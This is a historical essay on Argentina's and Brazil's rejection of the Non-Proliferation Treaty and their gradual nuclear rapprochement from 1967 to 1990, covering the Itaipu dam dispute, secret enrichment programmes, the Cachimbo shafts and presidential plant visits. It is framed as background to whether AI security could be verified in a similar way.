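# The Argentine-Brazilian Nuclear Inspection Agency (ABACC) and Whether AI Security Could Be Verified the Same Way

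## What the Non-Proliferation Treaty asked and why Argentina and Brazil refused it, 1967–1979

The Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC) is the body through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear sites. They founded it in 1991, when both could enrich uranium and neither belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that recognises five nuclear-weapon states and binds all other members not to acquire nuclear weapons. Both had rejected the treaty as unequal for more than twenty years, and they still refused it when they opened their plants to each other. Their record now interests people who want states to guard advanced AI systems against theft, because a few countries lead in AI and others may similarly refuse security rules that the leaders write and enforce. Whether other states might follow the example of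 Argentina and Brazil depends partly on exactly what the two refused and why.

### Reactor fuel and bomb material

The dispute over the NPT is rooted in physics. Natural uranium is almost all uranium-238. Only about seven atoms in a thousand are uranium-235, which sustains a chain reaction far more readily. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5 per cent uranium-235, and a weapon needs roughly 90 per cent. Raising this share is called enrichment, and the same kind of machine can do it for reactors or weapons.

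Enriching uranium to the low grade used in power stations takes most of the work needed to reach the high grade used in bombs. Of every thousand atoms in natural uranium, about seven are uranium-235. To raise their share to 4 per cent, a plant has to remove about 825 atoms of uranium-238, which leaves 175 atoms in total. To reach 90 per cent, it has to remove only about 167 more. A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has therefore learned most of what it would need to enrich it for a bomb, whatever its intentions.

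Plutonium offers another route. Inside a uranium-fuelled reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium, which can fuel other reactors or serve as the core of a weapon. Reprocessing chemically separates the plutonium from the rest of the spent fuel.

Safeguards are the accounting, inspection and surveillance meant to show that nobody has diverted nuclear material to weapons. A plant's operator keeps a ledger of the material that enters, leaves and remains. Inspectors compare the ledger with their own measurements, and they install seals and cameras so they can check what happened between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which governments set up in Vienna in 1957, does this work worldwide.

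In the 1960s, safeguards were usually a condition of a sale. A country that exported a reactor required the buyer to let the IAEA inspect that reactor and its fuel. If the buyer then built another plant with its own engineers and uranium, inspectors had no right to enter. Comprehensive safeguards close this gap by covering all nuclear material in a country, wherever it came from, and requiring the state to declare it. Argentina and Brazil accepted inspection of their nuclear imports, as the Argentine diplomat Rodrigo Mallea points out in *Claves históricas de la identidad nuclear argentino-brasileña*, but would not accept inspection of everything else.

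### Two classes of state

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the United Nations Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), has eleven articles, most of them short. Much of the treaty depends on a date in Article IX, which defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China met that definition, and no country that exploded its first device later could.

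Members other than the five nuclear-weapon states promise not to make or acquire nuclear weapons "or other nuclear explosive devices", and they accept comprehensive IAEA safeguards. The five promise not to hand such devices to anyone or help other states make them. They keep their own arsenals, and the treaty does not require them to admit inspectors.

The treaty offers two things in exchange. Article IV affirms every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits those with the technology to help spread it. Article VI commits all members to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, but it sets no deadline and specifies no first step. These terms are hard to change because any amendment needs the consent of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

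Article III also lets members sell nuclear material and equipment to countries without nuclear weapons only under safeguards. Suppliers at first took this to mean safeguards only on the goods they sold and on the material those goods produced. They could therefore keep selling to states outside the treaty, so Argentina and Brazil lost little in the early 1970s by not joining.

### "Disarming nations which were already disarmed"

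Brazil sat on the Eighteen-Nation Committee on Disarmament, the Geneva body that negotiated the treaty, and stated its main complaint there in April 1966, more than two years before the treaty opened for signature. Its delegate José Sette Camara (1966) argued in *Extracts from the Speech delivered by the Leader of the Brazilian Delegation* that nothing solid could be built on a renunciation by the non-nuclear countries alone. A year later, another Brazilian delegate, Silveira, conceded in a closed meeting that the treaty could not balance duties exactly. According to the Indian diplomat Trivedi, in *Non-Aligned Meeting*, Silveira then asked whether the others were ready to sign a treaty that put no obligations on the nuclear powers.

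The fullest version of this objection came after the treaty had opened for signature. In the record of the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 1611th Meeting* (1968), the Brazilian delegate, Castro, remarks that the Geneva committee had worked fast only once, when the aim was "disarming nations which were already disarmed". Castro said non-proliferation was really "non-armament", because it stopped the spread of weapons to new countries but not the growth of existing stockpiles. Castro also called the treaty's initial term of twenty-five years an advance admission of failure, because it implied that the world would still have nuclear and non-nuclear nations in the 1990s.

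Argentina used almost the same words. Decades later, its Mission to the UN recalled that a former Argentine representative had spoken of the "disarmament of the unarmed". According to Mallea, both countries argued that the treaty was discriminatory, because it wrote a division between states with nuclear weapons and states without them into law, and ineffective, because it did little to bring about disarmament.

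Brazil also objected on security grounds. Countries that gave up the bomb wanted a promise that nobody would use one against them. The nuclear powers offered a Security Council resolution on help for victims of nuclear attack, and Brazil abstained because it considered the resolution inadequate.

The negotiating procedure was also a grievance. The Brazilian diplomat Sérgio Duarte (2017), in *The role of Brazil in multilateral disarmament efforts*, recounts how the American and Soviet co-chairs rejected amendments from Brazil and other non-aligned members. When the co-chairs saw that the committee would not agree, they sent the draft to the General Assembly on their own authority, bypassing the committee's consensus rule.

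Argentina and Brazil also had objections beyond the general question of equality. Mexico's delegate, García Robles (1968), described that spring's bargaining in New York in a confidential report to his government, *Report of the Representative of Mexico, Ambassador Alfonso García Robles*. The Latin American delegations agreed on six changes to the draft, and Washington and Moscow adopted two of them almost word for word and three in part. Argentina and Brazil had said from the outset that the changes would greatly improve the text, but that they still could not support it because they found other provisions unacceptable, such as the ban on nuclear explosives. On 12 June 1968 the General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. Argentina and Brazil abstained, while every other member of the Latin American group voted in favour. Neither country signed the treaty.

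### The case for the treaty

According to the UN General Assembly record, William Foster of the United States replied directly after Castro spoke in November 1968. Foster argued that the treaty struck a fair balance because every country gained from having fewer nuclear powers and would share in civil nuclear energy. He spent much of the speech listing American support for civil nuclear programs abroad, including some 527,000 kilograms of enriched uranium under arrangement for foreign buyers, research reactor grants to twenty-six countries, and thousands of training places. He acknowledged that Article VI made disarmament an obligation and pointed to planned talks with Moscow on strategic missiles, which he said "events" had postponed. On security guarantees, he gave the American view that no responsible government could bind itself to automatic military action in unknown circumstances.

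This was a serious answer to the fear of losing access to technology, but it barely addressed the complaint about unequal status. Castro had asked for a standing UN body in which nuclear and non-nuclear states would jointly oversee security and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Foster opposed any such committee, arguing that it would duplicate existing agencies.

A better defence of the treaty starts from the danger of new arsenals. Five nuclear powers already existed in 1968, and a treaty that waited for them to disarm might have ended with fifteen. An unequal rule that stops the spread would then be worth having even if it makes an injustice permanent. This argument is more persuasive if one expects the five to disarm under Article VI, because the inequality would then be temporary. Duarte wrote almost fifty years later that the disarmament negotiations the article calls for had not yet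 taken place under the treaty, so Brazil's doubt in 1968 was at least reasonable.

### Peaceful explosions

A peaceful nuclear explosion is a nuclear blast said to be for civil engineering. Engineers in the nuclear powers took the idea seriously in the 1960s and studied such blasts for digging canals and extracting oil from shale. Foster told the UN that the United States meant to offer them as a service. Article V of the NPT promised the benefits to all members cheaply, with no charge for research, but only the nuclear-weapon states would possess the devices, and everyone else would have to buy the service from them.

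Brazil and Argentina saw this as a bar on a whole branch of technology. The declassified minutes of a secret meeting suggest how much this mattered to the Brazilian government. In the Wilson Center's *Minutes of the Fortieth Session of the Brazilian National Security Council* (1967), the council's secretary-general reports instructions to defend the right to peaceful nuclear energy and calls the inclusion of explosions "indispensable". Brazil was to seek allies in Sweden, West Germany and France, and to attract some of them with joint projects to connect river basins in Brazil.

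There is a strong technical objection to allowing peaceful nuclear explosives. A device that can move a mountain can also destroy a city, so a state that tests one for peaceful purposes has also tested a weapon. Canada's General Burns said in May 1968 that explosive devices of any type had to count as weapons if the treaty was to work. The Wilson Center's *Compilation of Comments on the Treaty of Tlatelolco* (1968), a Mexican digest of the UN debate, also shows El Salvador's delegate conceding that the technology for peaceful explosives can be used to make weapons. Ireland's delegate admitted that the treaty would put non-nuclear states at a disadvantage in this area, and hoped that scientists might one day be able to tell the two kinds of device apart, which they still cannot do.

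The documents suggest that both governments wanted to keep the option of building a bomb but had not decided whether to build one. At the same 1967 meeting in Brasília, the minister of mines and energy worried that a passage on military research could lead a reader to "deduce that Brazil is preparing for the bomb". The minister called that reading wrong and proposed adding the words "peaceful applications". In the 1970s President Ernesto Geisel reportedly told the council that the government had no intention of building nuclear weapons but should leave the option open. Duarte denies that there was ever a race between the neighbours and cites studies of declassified papers in support. Duarte spent a career defending Brazil's position, but the documents fit that account fairly well.

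### Why the regional treaty did not yet bind them

Both countries could cite a treaty they preferred, the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. The region's states concluded it in Mexico City in February 1967. Brazil signed on 9 May 1967, as the Wilson Center's *Telegram from the Indian Embassy of Brazil* (1967) records, and Argentina signed later that year. Castro was referring to Brazil's signature when he told the UN that the country had already renounced nuclear weapons.

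The Treaty of Tlatelolco was not yet legally binding on Argentina or Brazil. Under Article 28, it would come into force only after every state in the region had ratified it, outside powers had joined two protocols, and safeguards agreements had been concluded with the IAEA. The first protocol was for outside countries with territories in the zone. The second was for the nuclear powers, who would promise not to use nuclear weapons against the members. A state could waive these conditions and be bound at once, and most did. Brazil ratified the treaty without waiving them, and Argentina did not ratify it. Neither position changed until the 1990s.

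Mallea attributes the delay partly to doubts about the reach of the safeguards and partly to outside powers' failure to commit to the protocols. The second reason had some force in 1968, when Britain and the United States had signed the nuclear powers' protocol but the Latin American delegations were still pressing the Soviet Union and France to do so. But the 1967 minutes show that Brazil also planned to wait. It would sign, declare its own reading of Article 18 definitive, and then wait for the conditions to be met. A critic could fairly say that Brazil got credit for a ban that did not yet restrict it.

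Article 18 of the Treaty of Tlatelolco allowed members to carry out nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes under international observation. Argentina and Brazil had fought together to include it, against American, British and Soviet opposition, and they read it as a right to build and use their own devices. The United States and Mexico read it together with Article 5, which defines a nuclear weapon partly by its suitability for use in war. They concluded that a peaceful device was lawful only if it differed from a weapon, and because no such device existed, members could not yet use the permission. Argentina's delegate to the UN, José María Ruda, wanted a similar clause in the NPT but did not get one.

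### Two nuclear programmes

The two countries approached nuclear energy quite differently. Argentina's National Atomic Energy Commission had four directors while the country had sixteen presidents. Its engineers built their own research reactors and insisted that local firms take part in whatever Argentina bought abroad. For electricity, they chose reactors that run on natural uranium and use heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow neutrons without absorbing many of them. In the 1960s, Argentine officials thought enrichment was beyond the reach of a country like theirs, and with natural uranium no foreign supplier of enriched fuel could shut the plant down.

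Argentina's first power station, Atucha I, was a 340-megawatt reactor from the West German firm Siemens. Construction began in 1968, and the plant started up in 1974. It depended on foreign heavy water, about 327 tons of it, from the United States and West Germany. Like any reactor of its type, it also made plutonium, though the whole plant was under safeguards. Argentina turned to Canada for its second station, under a contract that included technology transfer.

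Brazil had more institutions working on nuclear energy than Argentina but had achieved less. Some of its scientists had argued for natural uranium too, but the military government preferred to buy a complete plant. In 1971 it chose the American firm Westinghouse to build one at Angra dos Reis, on the coast between Rio de Janeiro and São Paulo. The reactor needed enriched uranium, which the United States was to supply. Scientists and officers complained that Brazilian engineers would learn little from a reactor that arrived finished, but the dependence on American fuel soon proved a greater weakness.

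### India's test and the suppliers' response

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device and described it as peaceful. The plutonium came from a Canadian-designed research reactor that used American heavy water. India was not a party to the NPT, so the explosion did not violate the treaty. The event nearly settled the argument over peaceful explosions, because India had done what Argentina and Brazil claimed the right to do, and almost everyone considered the device a bomb.

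As a result, the US Atomic Energy Commission soon withdrew its guarantee of fuel for Brazil's Westinghouse reactor. Brazil had already been talking to West Germany about enrichment, and in June 1975 the two signed an agreement far larger than anything Brazil had attempted. The plan was for eight power reactors of 1,300 megawatts each by 1990, at a cost of about $10 billion. West Germany would also supply the means to enrich uranium and reprocess spent fuel, giving Brazil every stage of the fuel cycle from mining uranium to separating plutonium. Brazil would enrich uranium with the jet nozzle, a West German method that forces uranium gas at high speed around a tight curve so that the heavier atoms drift outward. No one had yet proved it on an industrial scale. The West German government wanted orders for its reactor industry and a partner to help make the nozzle viable.

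The Brazilian government presented the plan as an answer to the oil crisis, which made little sense because Brazil got most of its electricity from dams and new reactors would save little oil. The plan was easier to understand as a way to stop depending on one supplier. Brazil accepted safeguards on all the equipment, material and technical information that came with the deal, which was more than any earlier buyer had agreed to. Washington was still not satisfied, because inspectors can report missing plutonium but cannot take back the plant that separates it or the operators' skills.

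Meanwhile, the main exporting states had begun meeting in London to agree common conditions for nuclear sales. They became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, and the IAEA published their first guidelines in early 1978. The guidelines called for particular care with enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water plants, but each government could apply them as it saw fit. Argentina and Brazil had no part in writing these rules, which changed the terms on which they had refused the NPT. They had understood that a country could stay out and still trade if it accepted inspection of what it bought. Some suppliers now wanted full NPT-style safeguards from states that had never joined. Mallea notes that Canada, on its own initiative, reopened its contracts with Argentina, including the technology transfer it had already negotiated.

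Jimmy Carter campaigned against the West German deal before winning the American presidency in November 1976, and he tried to stop it once in office. West Germany kept to the contract, but delays followed, which Duarte attributes partly to American opposition and Brazil's shortage of money. In March 1978 Carter signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act, which made comprehensive safeguards a condition of American nuclear exports, including to countries outside the NPT. The law threatened the supply of enriched uranium for Argentina's research reactors and Brazil's power stations.

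Both governments reacted by trying to do without suppliers. In the late 1970s, separately and in secret, each decided to develop its own enrichment and reprocessing, in Brazil's case through the armed forces. Roberto Ornstein, who ran the Argentine commission's international affairs from 1979, later said that the Argentine enrichment project was a consequence of Carter's policy. That probably overstates Carter's influence, since Brazil's government had approved a plan for the full fuel cycle in 1967 and Argentina had prized self-reliance from the beginning. The denials seem to have changed how the two countries pursued these technologies. Under the West German agreement, Brazilian enrichment would have had on-site inspectors. The new plants would have none, because no foreign supplier was involved to require them and neither country had accepted comprehensive safeguards.

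By 1979, each government disliked both of its options. Joining the NPT or accepting comprehensive safeguards would mean giving up a position it had defended at the UN for a decade. Continuing to refuse would leave its foreign contracts in doubt and its most sensitive work hidden from both its neighbour and the IAEA.

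## From a river dispute to open nuclear sites, 1979–1990

Argentine and Brazilian officials tried four times between 1967 and 1979 to draft a nuclear cooperation agreement, but failed each time. The two countries agreed on most nuclear questions, including their dislike of the NPT, but they were also quarrelling over a dam.

Much of the detail about these years comes from seven retired officials, three Argentine and four Brazilian, who took part in a three-day conference in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation* (Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler, 2015) contains the transcript. Historians call the method critical oral history. The organisers first interviewed the officials separately and gave them about 200 pages of documents from the period, many of them newly declassified. They then questioned the officials as a group, so that each person's memory could be checked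 against the documents and the others' accounts.

### The dam on the Paraná

In the 1970s Brazil and Paraguay were building Itaipu, a huge hydroelectric dam on the Paraná River, a few kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina planned another dam downstream, at Corpus, whose reservoir could rise far enough to flood Itaipu's turbines. Argentina also argued that an upstream country had to consult its neighbours before building, which Brazil denied. Brazil was counting on Itaipu for about 30 per cent of its energy. Some Argentines warned that Brazil could open the dam's gates and flood the plains of the River Plate.

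The river dispute held up almost all other business between Argentina and Brazil. In September 1976 Carlos Castro Madero, the naval officer who ran Argentina's atomic energy commission, proposed a joint declaration to dispel doubts about the two countries' nuclear ambitions. Brazil turned it down because President Geisel wanted to settle the dispute first. In January 1977, however, the foreign ministries issued a communiqué calling for regular technical exchanges, and the two nuclear commissions began to visit each other.

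In August 1977, Paul Findley, an American congressman from Illinois, took a bolder idea to both capitals. He proposed that Argentina and Brazil inspect each other outside the NPT, which might calm suspicions in Washington and elsewhere. Brazil's foreign ministry rejected the plan immediately. The Argentines were more interested and raised versions of it repeatedly over the following years, but the two governments did not adopt mutual inspection until 1990.

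João Figueiredo, a general who became Brazil's president in March 1979, wanted to end the river dispute within a year. He had lived in Buenos Aires as a boy while his father was in exile there. Most of the treaty text was ready. Negotiators had been haggling over the last 50 centimetres of water level when they realised that this was also the margin of error in their measurements. Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay signed the treaty in October 1979. Argentina accepted the Itaipu dam, and Brazil accepted Argentina as a party to the treaty governing the dam's use of the river. Although the treaty did not mention nuclear energy, it removed Brazil's reason for putting off the subject.

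### The accord between two military governments

Figueiredo flew to Buenos Aires in May 1980, the first Brazilian head of state to visit since 1935, and signed a nuclear cooperation agreement with General Jorge Videla, the head of Argentina's military government. Roberto Ornstein of the Argentine commission told the Rio conference that Castro Madero had hoped the agreement would help convince the world that neither country had a military programme. Castro Madero expected American pressure to grow and other Western suppliers to follow Washington. He thought convincing the world was the only defence, and that the best way to do it was for the two countries to work together in public. Parts of both armies resisted, and the two presidents overruled them.

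The agreement came with four industrial exchanges, and two of them worked. Argentina lent Brazil natural uranium, which Brazil repaid with a little extra as interest. Argentina also pressed Siemens, its reactor supplier, to have the lower part of the pressure vessel for its Atucha II power station made in Brazil. A plan to sell Brazil an Argentine method for purifying uranium ore collapsed when Argentine geologists found that the method would not work on the Brazilian deposit and told the Brazilians. Argentina was also to supply metal tubes for the fuel of Brazil's Angra reactor, but nobody had consulted the company that ran the reactor, and it refused to test them.

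The accord covered the parts of the two programmes that were already fairly open. By then, both governments were secretly working on enrichment, and neither told the other. Ornstein, who helped negotiate the accord and had been Castro Madero's friend since childhood, did not yet know that his commission was building an enrichment plant.

Argentina's war with Britain over the Falkland Islands in 1982 could easily have revived old fears in Brazil, where part of the navy and much of the press were hostile to Argentina. But Figueiredo's government backed Argentina's legal claim to the islands, though not the invasion, and represented Argentine interests in London after Argentina and Britain broke off relations. Rubens Ricupero, then head of the Americas department in Brazil's foreign ministry, thought this did much to ease old suspicions among the military.

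### Argentina's advance notice in 1983

On 18 November 1983 Argentina announced that it had enriched uranium at Pilcaniyeu, a site in Patagonia. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through porous membranes. The lighter molecules pass through only slightly faster, so the gas has to go through many membranes, and the compressors use a great deal of electricity.

The Argentines had tried hard to hide the plant, mainly from the United States. When American satellite photographs raised doubts, the US embassy's nuclear attaché asked to visit, and the Argentines staged a tour with everything camouflaged. But before the public announcement, President Reynaldo Bignone sent Brazil's president, Figueiredo, a personal letter with the news, which soon leaked to the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo*. The rest of Latin America heard through its ambassadors in Buenos Aires.

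Brazil now knew from the letter that the plant existed and roughly what it did, but still had no access to it. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat on the staff of Brazil's National Security Council, remembered surprise in Brasília, because Brazilians had expected Argentina to concentrate on plutonium. A colleague at the embassy in Buenos Aires then studied the electricity supply around Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it could not support enrichment on any significant scale, which gave Brazil a reason for calm that did not depend on believing the letter.

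Brazil did not disclose in return that it had eight centrifuges running in São Paulo. A centrifuge spins uranium gas so fast that the heavier molecules collect near the wall, and it uses far less electricity than diffusion. The engineers tested the machines behind sandbags because an early one had exploded. According to Mallea and colleagues, the Argentine announcement led Brazil to redouble this work.

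It also produced a diplomatic opening. Within weeks, Brazil's foreign minister suggested to his incoming Argentine counterpart that the two countries jointly renounce peaceful nuclear explosions, and in 1984 an aide, Roberto Abdenur, repeated the offer in a strictly personal capacity. Argentina accepted, but the Brazilian ministry then found no support elsewhere in its government and withdrew the offer. *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina* (Spektor 2015) reverses the roles, with Argentina proposing and Brazil refusing. The conference version is more convincing, because officials from both sides agreed on it and the organisers had a written record of Abdenur's approach. In either version, Brazil's diplomats could not speak for the people who ran its nuclear work.

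### The summit at Foz do Iguaçu

Raúl Alfonsín took office as Argentina's elected president in December 1983. Brazil's return to civilian rule was messier. Congress chose Tancredo Neves as president, but he fell ill on the eve of his inauguration in March 1985 and died. His vice-president, José Sarney, became president without a popular mandate and depended on the army's goodwill.

That same month Alfonsín proposed that the two countries apply safeguards to each other. Brazil declined but agreed to keep talking. Its nuclear sector was split among several agencies and military services, and the managers feared that whoever controlled mutual inspections would use them against rivals at home. Castro Neves recalled that everybody favoured safeguards on somebody else's programme. The navy was happy to see inspectors at the air force's sites, and the air force was happy to see them at the nuclear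 commission's.

The weeks before the presidents' first meeting were tense. In September 1985 Brazil's army minister, General Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, told the press that Argentina could test a bomb at any time and asked for more money for Brazil's nuclear programme. In October Brazilian military aircraft twice left their filed routes and flew over Pilcaniyeu. Argentina asked for an explanation, but Alfonsín decided not to raise the matter with Sarney.

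The two presidents met in November 1985 at Foz do Iguaçu, near the dam. By visiting Itaipu with Sarney, Alfonsín in effect announced that Argentina regarded the river dispute as closed. The Argentines remember Alfonsín inviting himself, while Sarney always maintained that the invitation was his idea. The presidents declared jointly that their nuclear programmes were purely peaceful, but the declaration did not commit either country to open any buildings. They also set up a working group of diplomats and nuclear officials, which met about every four months. Brazil had offered the group as a substitute for the mutual safeguards Alfonsín had proposed.

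### Brazil's parallel programmes

From 1979 Brazil ran two nuclear programmes. The official one used West German technology under IAEA safeguards. The other, which Brazilians came to call the parallel or autonomous programme, used equipment that Brazil built itself or acquired quietly abroad, and no inspector had access to it. This second programme was split into several, because the navy, air force and army each wanted their own laboratories and budget.

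The navy's program was the largest and the best run. It developed the centrifuges with IPEN, a research institute in São Paulo, and also worked on a small reactor and a hull for a nuclear-powered submarine. Spektor notes that the navy argued against building weapons and won the contest for resources. The air force tried to enrich uranium with lasers at São José dos Campos. Castro Neves describes this effort as a disaster and says some of its money was spent on redecorating commanders' offices. The army had no project, so it invented one to build a graphite-moderated reactor. It imported some graphite, never used it and eventually auctioned it off.

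Money and material came partly from abroad. Brazil agreed to sell Iraq 80 tons of uranium dioxide at a very high price and delivered 16 before the Iran–Iraq war disrupted the deal. Castro Neves believed the proceeds helped pay for the parallel work. China enriched a small quantity of Brazilian uranium, most of it to 20 per cent, for research reactors. Castro Neves was almost sure that one container came back enriched to more than 90 per cent, which is weapon grade, though the amount was very small and China had required a promise of peaceful use.

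*Nuclear Rapprochement in Argentina and Brazil* (Doyle, 1999), a summary of a workshop with former officials at Los Alamos, found little evidence that either country had ever made a concrete decision to build a nuclear bomb. But it also reports that some in the Brazilian military wanted the ability to make a nuclear explosive. José Goldemberg, who oversaw the nuclear programme as science minister in 1990, believed the air force would have designed the explosive.

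Castro Neves described the thinking inside the National Security Council in similar terms. Enrichment, reprocessing and small reactors would together give Brazil the means to build an explosive if a government ever decided to. The air force minister, Délio Jardim de Mattos, sent President Figueiredo a document proposing a "peaceful" nuclear explosion on 14 March 1985, the day before the new civilian president was due to take office. The explosion was meant to show what the military regime had achieved. According to the document, Brazil had neither enriched uranium to explosive grade nor separated enough plutonium, so the plan relied on the little container from China, which technicians considered practically unfeasible. Castro Neves drafted advice telling the president, in politer language, that the plan was madness, and Figueiredo dropped it.

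This account rests on one man's memory of a paper, but it fits the other evidence. In 1985 the president and the council's staff treated a nuclear test as absurd but kept funding work that would make one possible later. The council had taken much the same position in 1967.

### The shafts at Cachimbo

In August 1986 *Folha de São Paulo* reported that Brazil's air force had drilled two deep shafts to test nuclear explosives at Serra do Cachimbo, a military range in the north of the country. Brazil quickly handed Argentina an unsigned note. According to Adolfo Saracho, then director of nuclear affairs at Argentina's foreign ministry, Brazil said in the note that the shafts were for radioactive waste.

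That explanation was weak because the range sits on a large body of groundwater, which makes it a bad place to bury waste, as Brazil's own surveyors concluded. Ornstein said that Argentina would never have chosen such a site for that purpose, and that his colleagues accepted that someone might have intended the shafts for a test. Castro Neves, who visited in 1984 and 1985, saw no equipment for an explosion or for storing waste, and pointed out that the groundwater ruled out a test there too. He also said that drilling a test shaft before having a device was doing things in the wrong order.

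The Argentines nevertheless let the matter drop. Saracho said that relations were very good at the time and that Argentina "did not ask for more" than the Brazilian note. The Argentines judged that a public row would do harm and that Brazil had no device to put down the hole. They also knew how divided the Brazilian programme was, so the shafts looked like the work of one service acting alone. Argentine officials repeatedly told Spektor that they had adopted a policy of "strategic patience", pushing for more openness while accepting that Brazil, with its quarrelling agencies, would follow slowly. Argentina had also hidden an enrichment plant until three years earlier, which made it harder to express outrage.

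The participants in 2012 remembered bewilderment rather than alarm over Cachimbo, but there is some reason to doubt that they were so calm. At an earlier meeting of experts and former officials in Israel in 1996, nobody challenged the claim that Cachimbo had seriously worried officials and scientists on both sides. Argentina's actions at the time support the 2012 account. It announced no change in its own programme, and the working group went on meeting. In December 1986, four months after the leak, Argentine nuclear officials visited the laboratory at IPEN where the Brazilian navy had been conducting secret enrichment and reprocessing research.

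### The presidents' visits

Alfonsín next invited Sarney to Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. Sarney came in July 1987 with about a hundred people, and Argentine technicians answered their questions. Castro Neves recalled that the first reaction in Brasília to the invitation was that Brazil would have to open its own plant in return. Saracho insisted that Argentina meant the invitation as a unilateral gesture, although it had certainly thought about reciprocity. Argentina belonged to a group of six countries publicly urging Washington and Moscow to disarm, and Alfonsín felt it should set an example. In their joint statement, the presidents promised to end the secrecy around both programmes.

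In September 1987 Brazil announced that it had mastered enrichment with centrifuges. Before the announcement, Sarney sent Ricupero, by then his special adviser, to Buenos Aires with a personal letter for Alfonsín. Bignone had written to Figueiredo in the same way in 1983. Ricupero thought the news made further agreement easier in Brazil because it showed that the country had caught up with Argentina. Brazilians had believed that they were behind, and sceptics in the nuclear sector had been unwilling to freeze the competition while that was so.

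In April 1988 Alfonsín visited Aramar, the navy's new enrichment centre at Iperó in São Paulo state. Sarney opened it to the Argentines against the advice of Rex Nazaré, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, who feared that pressure for more openness would keep growing. The navy's leaders didn't object, though some of its engineers disliked having the Argentines look around. Castro Neves admitted that part of the Brazilian worry was vanity, since each side was about to see the other's facilities and hoped its own would look better. The presidents turned the working group into a permanent committee. In November 1988 Sarney visited Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires, where Argentina was building a small plant to separate plutonium from spent fuel. American diplomacy had kept the plant from getting key components, and it was never completed. The two presidents also announced joint work on a fast breeder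 reactor, which can make more plutonium than it consumes, but neither government found the money and the project was gradually abandoned.

By the end of 1988 each country's officials had been inside the other's most sensitive plants, though the presidents' itinerary did not include Cachimbo. Ornstein said that visitors generally had unlimited access, except to manufacturing details with commercial value. They could judge a plant's size and what it was capable of, which was useful because the number of machines in a hall limits how much uranium it can enrich. But visitors could not tell from a tour how much uranium had already passed through the machines or where it had gone. To find that out, someone would have to keep accounts, measure the material and return without an invitation from the president. The Argentines avoided the word "inspection" at this stage and spoke of people getting to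 know each other's facilities.

Brazil's new constitution, adopted in October 1988, allows nuclear activity in the country only for peaceful purposes and with the approval of Congress. This gave civilians a say over programmes that the armed services had run from secret budgets. Under pressure from Congress, Sarney also merged the official and secret programmes under a reorganised nuclear commission that reported to him. However, Brazil had argued since the 1960s that some nuclear explosions were peaceful, and the constitution did not rule these out. It also arguably permitted a submarine reactor.

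The shafts at Cachimbo were still open when Sarney left office. He said in 2005 that he had ordered the site closed and that the military had ignored him. The Argentine nuclear officials were puzzled and annoyed that he had reopened a question they thought was settled, and Castro Neves suspected him of trying to make his own role look better. Sarney's elected successor, Fernando Collor, closed one of the shafts in front of the press on 18 September 1990. According to Spektor, the government kept denying what the site was for until that year.

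### Why they cooperated

Scholars have given two main explanations for this change. João Resende-Santos and Charles Kupchan see the rivalry as a security dilemma, in which each side mistakes the other's precautions for preparations to attack, so both arm although neither wants a war. As Spektor summarises their case, each country developed nuclear technology as insurance against the other, and by 1976 strategists on both sides thought both countries could build nuclear weapons. Argentina then declined while Brazil kept its position in the region. Argentina nearly went to war with Chile in 1978, lost a war to Britain in 1982 and saw its economy shrink. As the weaker country, it tried to constrain Brazil through agreements. Democracy helped because new civilian presidents wanted foreign commitments that would restrain their own militaries.

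John Redick, James Doyle and Paulo Wrobel doubt that Argentina and Brazil were ever in much of a nuclear arms race. On their account, the two countries competed for influence and prestige, and their armed forces planned for war with each other, but neither expected a nuclear attack. Both saw the NPT and the suppliers' rules as an effort to keep them backward, and pressure from Washington gave them more in common. Doyle writes that their security concerns about each other "were never overriding", which weakened any argument for a weapon.

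The order of events is strong evidence that democracy did not start the process. Generals settled the river dispute and signed the 1980 accord, and a general sent the advance notice of 1983. Argentina's defeat by Britain did not start it either, since that came two years after the accord. The near-war with Chile came before the accord and may have made Argentina keener to have a quiet border with Brazil. But Brazil had its own troubles, with a huge foreign debt, a dependence on imported oil, and generals who were losing control of the country. Cooperation therefore can't be explained only by a weak Argentina seeking shelter from a strong Brazil, which is at best half the explanation.

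Castro Madero's reason for wanting the accord suggests that outside pressure played a part, as does the care Argentina took to hide Pilcaniyeu from the Americans while warning Brazil. But Doyle reports that most participants in the Los Alamos workshop thought the United States had only limited direct influence on the change of policy. Export controls slowed projects and raised their costs, which mattered to governments short of money. They also strengthened both countries' resolve to build plants without safeguards. After the Findley visit, American diplomats gradually came to favour mutual inspection as a tolerable second best to the NPT.

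The case for a security dilemma rests on a fair amount of evidence that both sides watched and sometimes feared each other. Luiz Felipe Lampreia, then spokesman for Brazil's foreign ministry, remembered Argentina's 1978 decision to build the Ezeiza plant as perhaps the most anxious moment in the relationship. Shortly before he was due to become president, Neves asked the head of the nuclear commission whether Brazil was ready to react if Argentina did "something unacceptable". In Sarney's first year, army officers told the foreign minister that Brazil's ammunition would last five hours in a war with Argentina and that the army planned to retreat north to Curitiba. The Argentine armed forces, however, expected the Brazilians to reach Buenos Aires easily, and for decades Argentina left its north-eastern provinces without proper roads so as not to help an invader.

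Some of this was sincere and some of it was budget politics. Ornstein, a retired naval captain, said that armed forces need a likely enemy to justify their equipment. General Leônidas warned of an Argentine bomb when the Brazilian army was the service with no real nuclear project. The governments' responses to alarming discoveries are better evidence. Brazil responded to Pilcaniyeu by speeding up its own enrichment, so there was a technological race. But it did not start a crash weapons programme, and Argentina did not respond to Cachimbo in kind. Spektor found no sign in the documents or interviews that leaders on either side thought the other was close enough to a weapon to require a response.

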